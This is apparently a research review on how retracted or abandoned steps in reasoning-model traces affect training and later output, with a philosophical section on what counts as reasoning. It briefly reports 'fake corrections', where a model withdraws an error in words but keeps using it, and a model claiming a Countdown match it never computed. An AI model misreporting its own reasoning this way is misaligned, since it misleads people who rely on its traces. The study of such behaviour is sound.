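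| Training data | Method of answering | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Clean and broken solutions | The same | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| Clean and broken solutions | 32 samples, no going back | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| Clean and broken solutions | 32 samples, going back once | 73.5% | 64.1% |

Without sampling, the broken examples barely helped the smaller model and made the larger one worse. Backtracking added only 3 to 4 points. The rest of the gain came from sampling and selection, where the marker works as a built-in error detector. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models learn to detect errors more easily than to correct them.

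The table has no row for a model trained on clean solutions that samples 32 answers and selects among them by the same rule. The closest comparison, which uses a separate reward model to choose the best answer, reached 41.3% with 8 samples on the smaller model but fell to 25.6% with 32. So the marker probably accounts for some but not all of the 40 points.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the correct solutions from this search. After one round, the accuracy of single answers rose by about 40 points, to nearly the level of the full search. The examples with mistakes had helped the models find correct solutions, and training on those solutions taught them to answer in one pass.

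### Mistakes as preparation for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes, so training on examples with backtracking could be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy immediately. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models given the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Afterward, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama.

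They then fine-tuned Llama briefly on Countdown examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours, such as backtracking and checking. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Llama stayed at around 30 to 35% when the examples contained only placeholder tokens, even in a version with as many tokens as the real reasoning, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement.

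All of their sets of real reasoning included backtracking. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking would have been enough by itself.

A second experiment used more varied material. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained these behaviours, had a language model rewrite both groups in the same format, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen only if it had been trained on the group with the behaviours.

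This seems to conflict with Kou and colleagues' finding that 17 of 18 base models hardly ever wrote "wait" after reinforcement learning, although their accuracy generally rose a lot. The task may partly explain the difference, since Countdown requires more trial and error than many maths problems. The measure may also contribute, because a search for "wait" would miss what Qwen did late in training, when it stopped commenting on its failed combinations and just tried one after another.

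### How many mistakes to include

Cai and colleagues varied the number of backtracks in the examples used before reinforcement learning. They tested three tasks: Arc-1D, where the model infers a rule for changing a row of coloured cells, Countdown and Sudoku. These are the final accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Backtracks per example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
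| 1 | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

The best number was none for Arc-1D, one for Countdown and five for Sudoku. Two other models had the same best numbers on Arc-1D and Countdown. On Sudoku, Llama did best with ten, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.9% with five and zero with either one or ten. Training on Sudoku was evidently unstable, so the exact best number there means little. Three tasks are also too few to establish a general rule about difficulty, since they differ in many ways besides difficulty.

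Length is a possible confounder here too. In the Countdown runs with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, outputs averaged 109 tokens in the condition without backtracks and 796 in the condition with one. But outputs were about as long with two or three backtracks, and accuracy was lower than with one, so length can't be the whole explanation.

A later version of the paper adds tests with models released in 2026. Qwen3.5-2B also did best on Countdown with one backtrack, scoring 47.6% compared with 35.2% for none. In a preliminary test on MATH problems, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rewrote reference solutions to include one error and its correction. A very small model reached 25.7% after training that began with the rewritten solutions, compared with 20.8% when it began with the originals. However, the originals had not been rewritten at all, so the gain may have come from other changes by the stronger model,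 such as fuller explanations.

Cai and colleagues also found that starting from a model's own failed attempts generally worked about as well as starting from its successful ones. But reinforcement learning stalled when they paired each question with the reasoning for a different question. One of the resulting models had learned the wording of backtracking without learning to compare a result with the target. In a Countdown trace, it rejects 885, goes back a step, reaches 933 and writes that this matches the problem. It then submits an expression that none of its steps had calculated.

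### Pruning a trace before another model learns from it

Before training a smaller model on traces from a stronger one such as R1, developers can remove some of the discarded attempts. Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SLIM*, split R1's traces into attempts at phrases such as "Alternatively" and "Another method". They then had another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, look for five faults:

- The attempt proposes a method without trying it.
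- It works on the problem in an ineffective way.
- It skips logical steps.
- It ends without any conclusion.
- It repeats a check that the trace has already made.

About half of the attempts had at least one fault. Before deleting an attempt, QwQ checked whether later text used any of its variables, formulas or conclusions. If so, it stayed. In one trace, the first attempt derives a formula for an area but never applies it. The third attempt uses that formula, so the first has to stay.

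Being wrong and being retracted are not among the five faults. A failed approach can pass if it works through a method and explains why the method doesn't help. Treated as one attempt, steps 2 and 3 of the product-84 trace might well pass, because they test a definite set and give a reason for rejecting it. Even if they fail, the second check should protect them in ending B, because the proof reuses their sum.

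After the deletions, each remaining attempt gets a score equal to the share of the five criteria it meets, and the trace's score is the average of these, weighted by attempt length. If one attempt takes up three quarters of a trace and meets all five criteria, and another takes up the rest and meets three, the trace scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. Traces with few attempts tend to score higher. Yao and colleagues feared that a model trained mostly on short searches would explore too little, so they kept the mix of short and long searches close to the original.

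The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the resulting traces and tested it on four sets of maths problems. Deletion raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.6% when they used all 60,000 traces, but made no difference when they used a random third. Combining deletion with selection by score produced a larger gain. Accuracy was 58.9% with two thirds of the traces, pruned and chosen by score, compared with 56.2% with a random two thirds left unpruned.

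These gains are small and uneven. With the full data, deletion raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 29.2% to 35.0% but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 47.5% to 44.2%. Each set has only 30 problems, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The change in behaviour is clearer. After training on the pruned and selected traces, the model made an average of 6.7 attempts per problem, down from 8.5, and each attempt was about 12% longer. The total length fell by only 2%.

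### When a discarded attempt is worth keeping

For shallow problems with answers that are easy to check, clean solutions are usually better training data, because the model can make many attempts with little compute and keep one that works. Examples that include discarded attempts become more valuable as the search gets deeper, especially when reinforcement learning follows. The final answer in an example then matters less than whether the example shows a model testing its steps against the problem.

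That favours keeping an attempt if it includes the reason it failed or produces something that later steps use. Unfinished ideas and repeated checks are better to delete. The number of retractions is a poor guide to what to keep, since one backtrack per example improved results on Countdown and three made them worse.

It is uncertain how far this applies to large reasoning models, because most of the evidence comes from puzzles and the models trained on the examples had at most 7 billion parameters. None of these studies removed only the retracted steps from natural traces. SLIM comes closest, but it also deletes weak, unretracted passages and keeps well-explained retractions. Its gains therefore don't show whether the retracted steps themselves help or hinder the model trained on them.

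## Does a retracted step go on affecting what the model writes?

A retracted step does go on affecting what the model writes, at least in traces that go wrong. When researchers cut an abandoned branch out of a failed trace and let the model continue, it reaches the right answer more often than it does with the branch left in. Reasoning models still recover from most single mistakes, and how much a mistake hurts seems to depend mainly on how much of the trace is wrong and how early the mistake comes.

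### Why a retraction erases nothing

A retracted step stays in a reasoning model's context, the text it takes as input, so the model can't carry on as if it had never written the step. A search program that backs out of a dead end does carry on as if it had never tried that branch, unless it keeps a record of dead ends.

The model draws on its context through attention. For each new token, it gives every earlier token a score s, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information it has stored for those tokens:

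weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ)

In this standard form, no weight is exactly zero. If a token in a retracted step scores 4 points below another token, it still gets about one fifty-fifth of that token's weight. A model can learn to give retracted text very little weight, but writing "that set is out" doesn't automatically lower that weight.

A retracted step can also have an indirect influence. The model computes and stores information for each token when it processes that token. In the product-84 trace, step 2 is in the context when the model processes step 3, which rejects {2, 2, 3, 7}. Even if the model ignored step 2 when processing later tokens, it could still get some information about step 2 from what it stored for step 3.

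The active derivation is the same after step 3 as after step 1, so a simple search program would continue the same way from both points. A language model may continue differently because its context after step 3 still contains the retracted attempt and its rejection. Researchers can measure the effect of the attempt by resampling the continuation with and without it. The retracted text can also help, since ending B reuses the sum from step 2, and the rejection in step 3 may stop the model from proposing the same set again.

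### Cutting out a failed branch

Feng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on competition maths, using 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where a failed branch began. The model then continued eight times from each of three versions of the trace. One ended with the failed branch, one stopped just before it, and one replaced it with a short summary. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

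| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Like other resampling experiments, this one avoids the confounding that affects comparisons between whole traces. The continuations had no length limit, so the lower accuracy with the branch left in wasn't due to the models running out of space.

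The last column gives some idea of which part of a failed branch does the harm. For R1, replacing the branch with a summary produced more than four fifths of the gain from removing it, so the harm came mostly from the detailed working and not from the information that an approach had failed. For gpt-oss-120B's first failed branch, the summary produced less than a fifth of the gain. Either mentioning the idea was enough to mislead the model, or the summaries were poor.

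All of these traces had ended in a wrong answer, which made harmful branches more likely to turn up. In a successful trace, a failed branch might have steered the model away from a bad approach, and removing it could lower accuracy. The result also depends on where the trace is cut. If the version that keeps the branch ends before the model has rejected it, some continuations may carry on with the branch, and the accuracy gap then partly reflects failures to retract. Most continuations still failed after the branch was removed, so it was rarely the only problem.

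Feng and colleagues also generated 64 traces for each problem and picked the one with the smallest share of failed steps. On AIME 2025, these picks were about 5 to 13 points more accurate than random ones. They count this as causal evidence too, but it is much weaker because choosing among finished traces doesn't change any of the steps in them.

### Corrections in words only

A model can also announce a correction and go on using the mistake. In *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how errors in a trace lead to later ones. They used language models to find the errors and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each earlier error was to have caused a later one. Linking each error to its probable cause produces a set of trees, which they call a forest.

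They found that on AIME 2025, the first solution in each Qwen3-8B trace contained an average of 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, while later solutions contained 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each. That is roughly 50 errors in a first solution and nearly 70 in a later one. These numbers are surprisingly high for a model that gets 61% of the problems right, so the labels may include many harmless slips.

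When the researchers corrected an error partway down a tree, new errors kept appearing because the earlier mistake behind it was still there. Correcting the root error slowed the tree's growth, even after other errors had followed from it. The rule for active derivations also implies that withdrawing a false conclusion doesn't help much if the false premise stays.

In another experiment, they pointed out an error from the first fifth of Qwen3-8B's reasoning by inserting a prompt into the trace. They sorted the responses into true corrections, refusals and "fake corrections", in which the model changes the wording but its later reasoning still follows the original wrong logic.

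| Response to the prompt | During the first solution | During later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | about 5% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 31.1% |

A fake correction would mislead anyone who builds the active derivation from the model's words, because the model retracts a step in the text that later steps still depend on. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens without a prompt. It also can't separate the effect of being in a later solution from the effect of distance, since a later prompt refers to an error further back, and the model has had more time to build on that error.

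Jiang and colleagues conclude that the first solution is usually the best and that models should discard the rest. In Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME 2025, excluding those in which every solution was correct, later solutions changed a right answer to a wrong one in 15.5% of cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 5.4%. This is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' finding that final answers are slightly more accurate than first ones. The evidence that errors persist is stronger than the evidence that later solutions do more harm than good.

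### Planting a mistake

Most of the other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors in a model's reasoning, a method they also use to test faithfulness. These experiments don't measure separately whether the model notices the error and whether it recovers from it. If the model's final answer is wrong, it may have retracted the error and still been influenced by it, or it may never have retracted it.

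von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models usually recover. They took correct traces from nine reasoning models, altered each one at a point between 10% and 90% of the way through, and had the same model continue eight times. Some alterations added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others put in a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic. For most models and alterations, nearly every problem still got the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations.

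In one trace, the planted "fact" is that multiplying a two-digit number by 9 always gives 10 less than writing a 5 in front of it. The model responds "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and goes back to the equation in the problem. Models normally expressed doubt in about 15% of sentences. They did so much more often just after most alterations, but the rate returned to normal within about five sentences.

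A planted wrong step still made the trace 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote nearly five times as much, but it did that even after a harmless insertion.

Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the trace so far, adding no mistakes and keeping its content but removing many of the expressions of doubt. The reasoning model then continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences, and usually wrote less. So the style of earlier steps affects later ones, as does their content, and a visible "wait" may make later checking more likely even if the step it questioned was correct.

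Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found more damage. On 53 competition problems, they began the model's thinking with a wrong opening that averaged 1,355 tokens. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six problems, in seven of the eight models they tested. The eighth, Qwen3-235B-A22B, performed best, scoring 47.2% with no loss of accuracy.

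They also gave models a nearly complete correct solution as an opening, with the explicit final answer removed, and compared it with a copy in which they had changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 94.8% with the correct opening and 28.5% with the altered one. Because the correct opening gives the model most of the solution, the gap combines the help from a good opening with the harm from a bad one.

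The largest losses appear in work by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*. They started the thinking of R1's distilled models with one of four kinds of text:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the right question

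Every kind of unhelpful text lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original level. When asked to judge a text, the models could usually tell if it was rambling or about another question, but they had much more trouble spotting wrong solutions. The large models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, yet it still badly disrupted their own work.

Yang, Lee and colleagues read 30 failures in which the 70-billion-parameter model had started with a short piece of unrelated reasoning. In 28, the model carried on with the unrelated question. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but it checked only details of its work and didn't notice that it was solving the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution or a full-length solution to the altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but accuracy still reached only about half its normal level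 at best.

### Why some studies find recovery and others find damage

All three studies include models distilled from R1, so the choice of models can't be the main reason their results differ. The amount of correct reasoning around the mistake probably matters more. In von Recum and colleagues' traces, the model has already written some correct reasoning of its own that it can return to. In Yang, Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model has only the planted reasoning, which may include a final answer.

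von Recum and colleagues' own results support this explanation. On logic problems, they inserted the opening of an unrelated trace and then tested whether adding "Wait" helped. When the insertion came 10% of the way through, "Wait" raised the share of problems with at least five right continuations by 20.5 points, averaged across models. The models must therefore have been failing on at least that share without it. At 70% and 90% of the way through, the gain was less than 7 points.

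The studies also chose their material differently, with one selecting for easy recovery and two for difficult recovery. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved. Liao and colleagues used harder problems and kept only wrong openings from which two other models had failed to recover. Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had already failed.

Von Recum and colleagues' measure of recovery also hides small losses. Suppose a planted mistake lowers the chance of a right answer from 100% to 90% on every problem, a loss similar to those in the other two studies. The model would still have a 99.5% chance of getting at least five of eight attempts right, so it would look almost perfectly robust.

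Early mistakes seem to matter most when the model hasn't yet noticed them. Feng and colleagues found almost no relation between how early the first failed step came and whether the final answer was right, but they counted only steps the model had abandoned as failed.

The effect of model size is harder to explain. Larger models generally recovered better in von Recum and colleagues' experiments. But Yang, Lee and colleagues found that the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest with short pieces of unrelated reasoning at the start, and they saw similar patterns in two other model families. Larger models were better at recognising that the text was irrelevant but also more inclined to continue it.

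### When the mistake belongs to someone else

Some failures to retract come from the place where the mistake appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's / accuracy when it is the user's)

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% in 14 models without reasoning training. For comparison, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's and 28% of the time when it was its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The models Tsui tested could correct many of the errors but didn't do so in their own text. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

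Reasoning models corrected their own errors almost as often as a user's, and sometimes more often, so their blind spot was small or even negative. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 reached the right answer on school maths problems 91.6% of the time when the error was its own and 88.9% when it was the user's. Tsui attributes this to training data with many examples of correction. After fine-tuning on only 5,306 reasoning traces, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model had a blind spot 76% smaller.

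In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) left a false claim in the model's own thoughts, added an identical copy labelled as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, and the significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths tasks, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false claims when they appeared only in its thoughts, but it rejected 86.7% of them when they also appeared as a memory. In a control with another model, repeating the claim inside the thoughts barely helped, so the label mattered more than the repetition.

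Reasoning models again differed less. The change was not significant for gpt-oss-20B, and R1 rejected the claim in every trial, though there were only 10 to 13 trials per label.

Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections of the false claim. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning it, and the labels made little difference to final accuracy. A wrong step can therefore stop affecting the answer without being retracted, and it can still affect the answer after a fake correction.

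### Deleting text while the model runs

If withdrawn text does harm by staying in the context, one remedy is to delete it. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained small models to write three special markers that show which text to erase. A "call" marker opens a stretch of working, a "separator" ends it and introduces its result, and a "return" marker closes the result. As soon as the return marker appears, a program applies this rule:

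context, call, thoughts, separator, answer, return → context, answer

The thoughts and all three markers disappear, and the model continues from the shorter text. The rule also works on nested stretches of text, so a model can solve a subproblem, keep its result and later erase the larger attempt that contained it.

Deleting the thoughts also removes their indirect influence through the model's stored information for the answer. The model first computes this information from text that includes the thoughts, so *PENCIL* recomputes it after deleting them. The deleted thoughts can then affect the model only through the words of the answer.

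The longest text the model has to hold at any one time becomes much shorter:

| Task | Longest text without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding values that satisfy a logical formula with 10 variables (SAT) | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens |
| A harder version with "for all" and "there exists" (QBF) | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens |
| A logic puzzle about five houses (Einstein's puzzle) | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens |

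The model still writes as many tokens in total, but each new token has far fewer earlier ones to attend to. In theory, for a computation that takes T steps and needs S units of memory, the text the model must keep in context grows with S, rather than with T as in an ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy also improved, with the model scoring 100% on the 10-variable QBF problems with deletion and 73% without it.

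Deleting a retracted step can lead the model to make the same mistake again. Suppose that deletion removes steps 2 and 3 of the product-84 trace and leaves no answer in their place. The model then continues from the text it had after step 1. If it always picks the most likely token, it will propose {2, 2, 3, 7} again and keep repeating the same steps. If it samples and has an 80% chance of making that proposal each time, it will repeat the mistake four times on average before trying something else. A short answer such as "{2, 2, 3, 7} repeats a 2" would probably prevent this, but it would not preserve the sum that ending B needs.

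*PENCIL* largely avoids the problem through its choice of tasks. Its training examples come from an algorithm that tries "true" and then "false" for each variable in a fixed order. When a branch fails, its result stays in the text and indicates which value to try next. R1's traces have no such order, and a model working on an open-ended problem would have to judge what is worth keeping from a failed attempt.

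Feng and colleagues' experiment with summaries comes closest to testing this on natural traces. For R1, keeping a summary was a little over one point worse than removing the branch entirely, which seems a small loss for a record of what went wrong. Removing the branch without any record still gave the best results, so repeated mistakes can't have cancelled out the benefit in those traces. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines *PENCIL*'s rule with a memory outside the context, another place to keep information the model will need after the working is deleted.

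## Do retracted steps belong to the reasoning?

Whether a retracted step belongs to the reasoning depends partly on what "reasoning" means. If it means the activity of working a problem out, retracted steps belong. If it means whatever supports the final answer, most of them don't, although a retracted step can still supply something the answer needs. Philosophers argued about both meanings long before reasoning models existed. Defining the word resolves some of their disagreements, but not all.

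### Reasoning as changing one's mind

*Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) argues that reasoning is different from proof, though people often treat them as the same. In a proof, premises imply a conclusion. Reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, and it removes them as well as adding them. Suppose someone believes p, and also believes that if p then q. These beliefs imply q, but if q is absurd, the sensible response may be to stop believing p.

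Step 3 of the product-84 trace involves a choice of this kind. The model can't consistently accept that {2, 2, 3, 7} works, that it contains 2 twice, and that the integers must be distinct, but logic alone doesn't determine which claim to give up. The model rejected the first claim, which was right because the problem states that the integers must be distinct and anyone can count the 2s. A finished proof doesn't record this decision because it contains only the claims that were kept.

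This suggests an argument for what we can call the activity view:

1. Reasoning is the activity of revising what one accepts.
2. Retracting a step is a way of revising what one accepts.
3. A retraction makes sense only together with the step it withdraws.
4. Therefore, retracted steps and their retractions both belong to the reasoning.

Premise 1 seems to leave out reasoning that changes no beliefs. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, adopts Harman's picture, in which a person starts with some beliefs and ends by adding new ones or giving up old ones. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, replies that people also draw inferences from suppositions, and even from claims they think are false. Someone can suppose that an allowed set has a sum below 14, in order to derive a contradiction, without ever believing it. Wright proposes treating supposing as a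 kind of acceptance that holds only within a context. With that change, premise 1 still holds, because the reasoner accepts the supposition and later drops it.

Premise 2 is too broad. A person can lose a belief by forgetting it, and forgetting isn't reasoning. In the logic puzzle that Li and colleagues traced, Qwen3-8B stopped working on Case 2 without finding anything wrong with it. The premise is defensible only for retractions that respond to something, such as the repeated 2. A model that rejects a correct solution because of an arithmetic error has still reasoned, though poorly. But if a model writes "wait" out of habit and a different answer happens to follow, the activity view gives no grounds to call the change reasoning.

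Harman's own theory creates a difficulty for premise 3. Feldman (1989), reviewing Harman's book *Change in View*, explains that on this theory people can't remember their original justifications for most beliefs and shouldn't try, because it would clutter their minds. They should give up a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. So someone deciding whether to keep a belief usually doesn't need to know its history. A retraction may have been essential when it happened but have no bearing on whether the resulting belief is good.

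The point about memory applies less well to reasoning models, whose earlier steps usually stay in their context. But clutter can reduce their accuracy too. Feng and colleagues found that removing failed branches made models more accurate.

Psychologists care about the whole activity because dead ends are valuable data about the thinker. In K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's method of protocol analysis, people say their thoughts aloud while solving a problem, and researchers study the transcripts. Two people may give the same solution to the product-84 problem after one has tried numbers at random and the other has worked from the factors, and only their abandoned work shows the difference. Researchers can use that work as evidence without supposing that it supports the solution. A model's trace can serve as the same kind of evidence only if it reflects how the model works, which cannot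 be assumed.

### Reasoning as what the answer rests on

The rival view works backwards from the answer. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) contrasts how a thinker finds a theorem, which he calls the context of discovery, with how the thinker presents it to others, which he calls the context of justification. Actual thinking is vague and skips steps, so Reichenbach leaves it to psychology. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, studies a "rational reconstruction" of that thinking, in which steps that can be justified replace the real ones. Retracted steps seem to belong to the context of discovery.

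Reichenbach requires a reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking, so not every valid proof qualifies. Endings A and B both prove that the least sum is 14, but a reconstruction of ending B would have to use its inequality, not the list of sets from ending A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a more precise notion, in which a belief is based on a reason if the person holds the belief for that reason. Someone may have read a reliable forecast of rain but expect rain only because their knee aches. The forecast is a good reason to expect rain, but their belief isn't based on it.

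We can now state the support view:

1. A step belongs to the reasoning behind an answer only if the answer rests on it.
2. An answer doesn't rest on a step that the reasoner has rejected.
3. A reasoner who has retracted a step has rejected it.
4. Therefore, retracted steps don't belong to the reasoning behind the answer.

Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, gives a reason to doubt premise 1. Boghossian argues that people are responsible for how they manage their beliefs, and that we can't explain this responsibility without looking at inference as a psychological process. Boghossian therefore disagrees with a prominent philosopher who had said that this process belongs to the context of discovery and doesn't matter to epistemology.

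The point also applies to searches. Suppose two models finish with the same valid proof. The first tested each earlier attempt against the problem's conditions, while the second dropped attempts at random until one worked. By premise 1, the reasoning behind their answers is the same. The first search was clearly more rational, though according to *The Fall of Reichenbach*, philosophers usually take Reichenbach to rule out rational reconstructions of discovery. A defender of premise 1 can accept that the first search was more rational and reply that the premise is only about what supports an answer, not how well a model searches.

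Premises 2 and 3 have a less obvious problem. Premise 2 draws on a theory by the philosopher Keith Allen Korcz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an example about the poet Pablo Neruda. Someone reasons that Neruda was a revolutionary, that every great poet is a revolutionary, and that Neruda must therefore have been a great poet. This person later realises that the inference is invalid, but also comes to believe that Neruda won the Nobel Prize and that only great poets win it. They still believe that Neruda was a great poet, and they still accept both original premises, but the belief no longer rests on those premises. Similarly, 14 in the product-84 trace rests on an illegal set after step 2 and on a legal one after step 4.

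For Korcz, rejecting a reason means believing that it is no longer a good reason, without also believing that it is one. Writing "that set is out" may not meet this standard, because Jiang and colleagues found "fake corrections", in which a model withdraws an error in words but keeps reasoning from it.

The argument works only when a model that withdraws a step also stops using it. If "rejected" means only that the model has disowned the step in words, premise 3 is true but premise 2 is false, because an answer can rest on a disowned step. If it means that the model has stopped relying on the step, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 is false for any fake correction.

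Even a sincere retraction may apply to only part of a step. The retraction in step 3, for example, applies to the set in step 2 but not to the addition. So premise 3 is more plausible for individual claims than for whole steps.

### Reasoning as what gets used

A third proposal, the use view, is that a discarded attempt belongs to the reasoning if it rules something out or supplies something the model keeps. Computer scientists in the 1970s built programs that recorded both kinds of contribution.

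In 1977, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman described a program for analysing electronic circuits that had to guess the states of components such as transistors. If its guesses led to a contradiction, it identified the guesses responsible and recorded that combination to avoid trying it again. In *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) turned this into a general method. A truth maintenance system stores a justification with each belief. When a belief changes, the system rechecks every belief that depends on it. The absence of another belief can also be a justification, so a program can hold an assumption until it finds evidence against it.

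Suppose such a program is looking for an allowed set with a product of 84 and a sum below 14. It assumes that 14 is in the set, and then that the set has three members. The other members must then multiply to 6, so they add up to at least 5, and the total is at least 19. A simple search would go back to its latest assumption and try sets of two members and then four, failing each time for the same reason. The truth maintenance system checks the justifications, finds that the failure doesn't depend on the number of members, and goes straight back to the assumption about 14. Doyle calls this dependency-directed backtracking.

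The system also records the failure as a conditional statement: if 14 is in the set, the sum is at least 19. This statement is still true after the system drops the assumption, so the system can use it to avoid the same failure later. It keeps any unrelated results it has found.

The use view then rests on this argument:

1. A step belongs to the reasoning behind an answer exactly when the answer depends on what the step contributed.
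2. A discarded attempt can contribute by ruling out an option or supplying a result.
3. An answer depends on some of these contributions and not on others.
4. Therefore, some discarded attempts belong to the reasoning behind an answer and others don't.

An opponent of premise 2 could say that only the lesson from an attempt contributes. A truth maintenance system keeps the conditional statement and drops the assumption. Similarly, the model could have calculated the sum that ending B needs without proposing an illegal set. That is true, but in this trace the sum came from that proposal, so cutting step 2 would remove part of the proof unless ending B repeats the addition.

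Premise 3 is plausible but hard to apply, because finding out what an answer depends on requires an experiment, such as Macar's resampling, that tests what would have happened otherwise.

How much an answer depends on retracted steps also varies with the question. In Countdown, any expression that reaches the target is a complete and correct answer, whether or not the model tried other branches first. But if a question asks for the smallest possible sum and the model answers 14, the proof has to rule out every smaller sum, and a failed branch can be part of it.

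The main objection to premise 1 is that an answer can depend on a step that doesn't support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, and spills hot tea on one leg. The belief that Sylvia is there helps cause the belief that the leg hurts, but it isn't a reason for that belief. A retracted step could lead to a right answer just as accidentally.

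Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes. The belief about Sylvia causes the belief about the leg only by way of the accident, so it doesn't count. This works less well for language models, because a retracted step can directly affect the answer through attention without supporting it. McCain's rule is also awkward for long arguments. If someone infers q from p and then t from q, the rule implies that the belief in t rests on q but not on p. The conclusion of a good long derivation would then not rest on most of the steps, although McCain can still say that it depends on them.

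Korcz instead requires every link in the causal chain to be a belief, a reason or an inference, which excludes the spilled tea. But this requirement helps only if we can tell an inference from one thought merely causing another.

### What makes a step an inference?

Boghossian gives the example of a depressed person who, whenever they think "I am having so much fun", goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, and the content of both matters, but the person doesn't infer the second from the first. According to Boghossian, this is because they don't take the first thought to support the second. The general rule, called the taking condition, is that a thinker infers q from p only if they take p to support q and conclude q because of that.

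A thinker can be wrong that the premises support the conclusion, so bad inferences still count as inferences. Boghossian says this view explains why it makes sense to hold people responsible for how they reason, since they have in some way approved the inference. It also explains why some inferences seem impossible. An ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, because they can't see that the axioms support it without the steps in between.

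The condition also offers an explanation of retractions. It would be very odd to say "p, so q, but p doesn't support q." If inferring q involves taking p to support it, the last clause contradicts the rest. A model that writes "that doesn't follow" and then uses the inference anyway has the same conflict spread over several lines of its trace.

But McHugh and Way (2016) point out in *Against the Taking Condition* that explaining the conflict doesn't require the full taking condition. The explanation only requires that someone who infers q from p doesn't take p *not* to support q, and that person may have no view about support at all. McHugh and Way also argue that the full condition demands too much, because young children and animals seem able to reason without a concept of support.

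Wright argues that the taking condition leads to a regress, in which every inference needs another one before it. If the thinker's view that the premises support the conclusion is general, covering all inferences of a certain kind, the thinker must first infer that the present case is of that kind. If the view is only about the present case, the thinker must derive it from something more general, since people can make endlessly many different inferences, and this also takes an inference.

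Wright therefore drops the condition. On this simpler proposal, someone infers q from p if they accept p and move to accepting q for the sole reason that they accept p. A child or a smart dog can act for a reason without thinking about reasons. Wright admits that the proposal leaves open the hard question of what it takes for something to be a thinker's actual reason.

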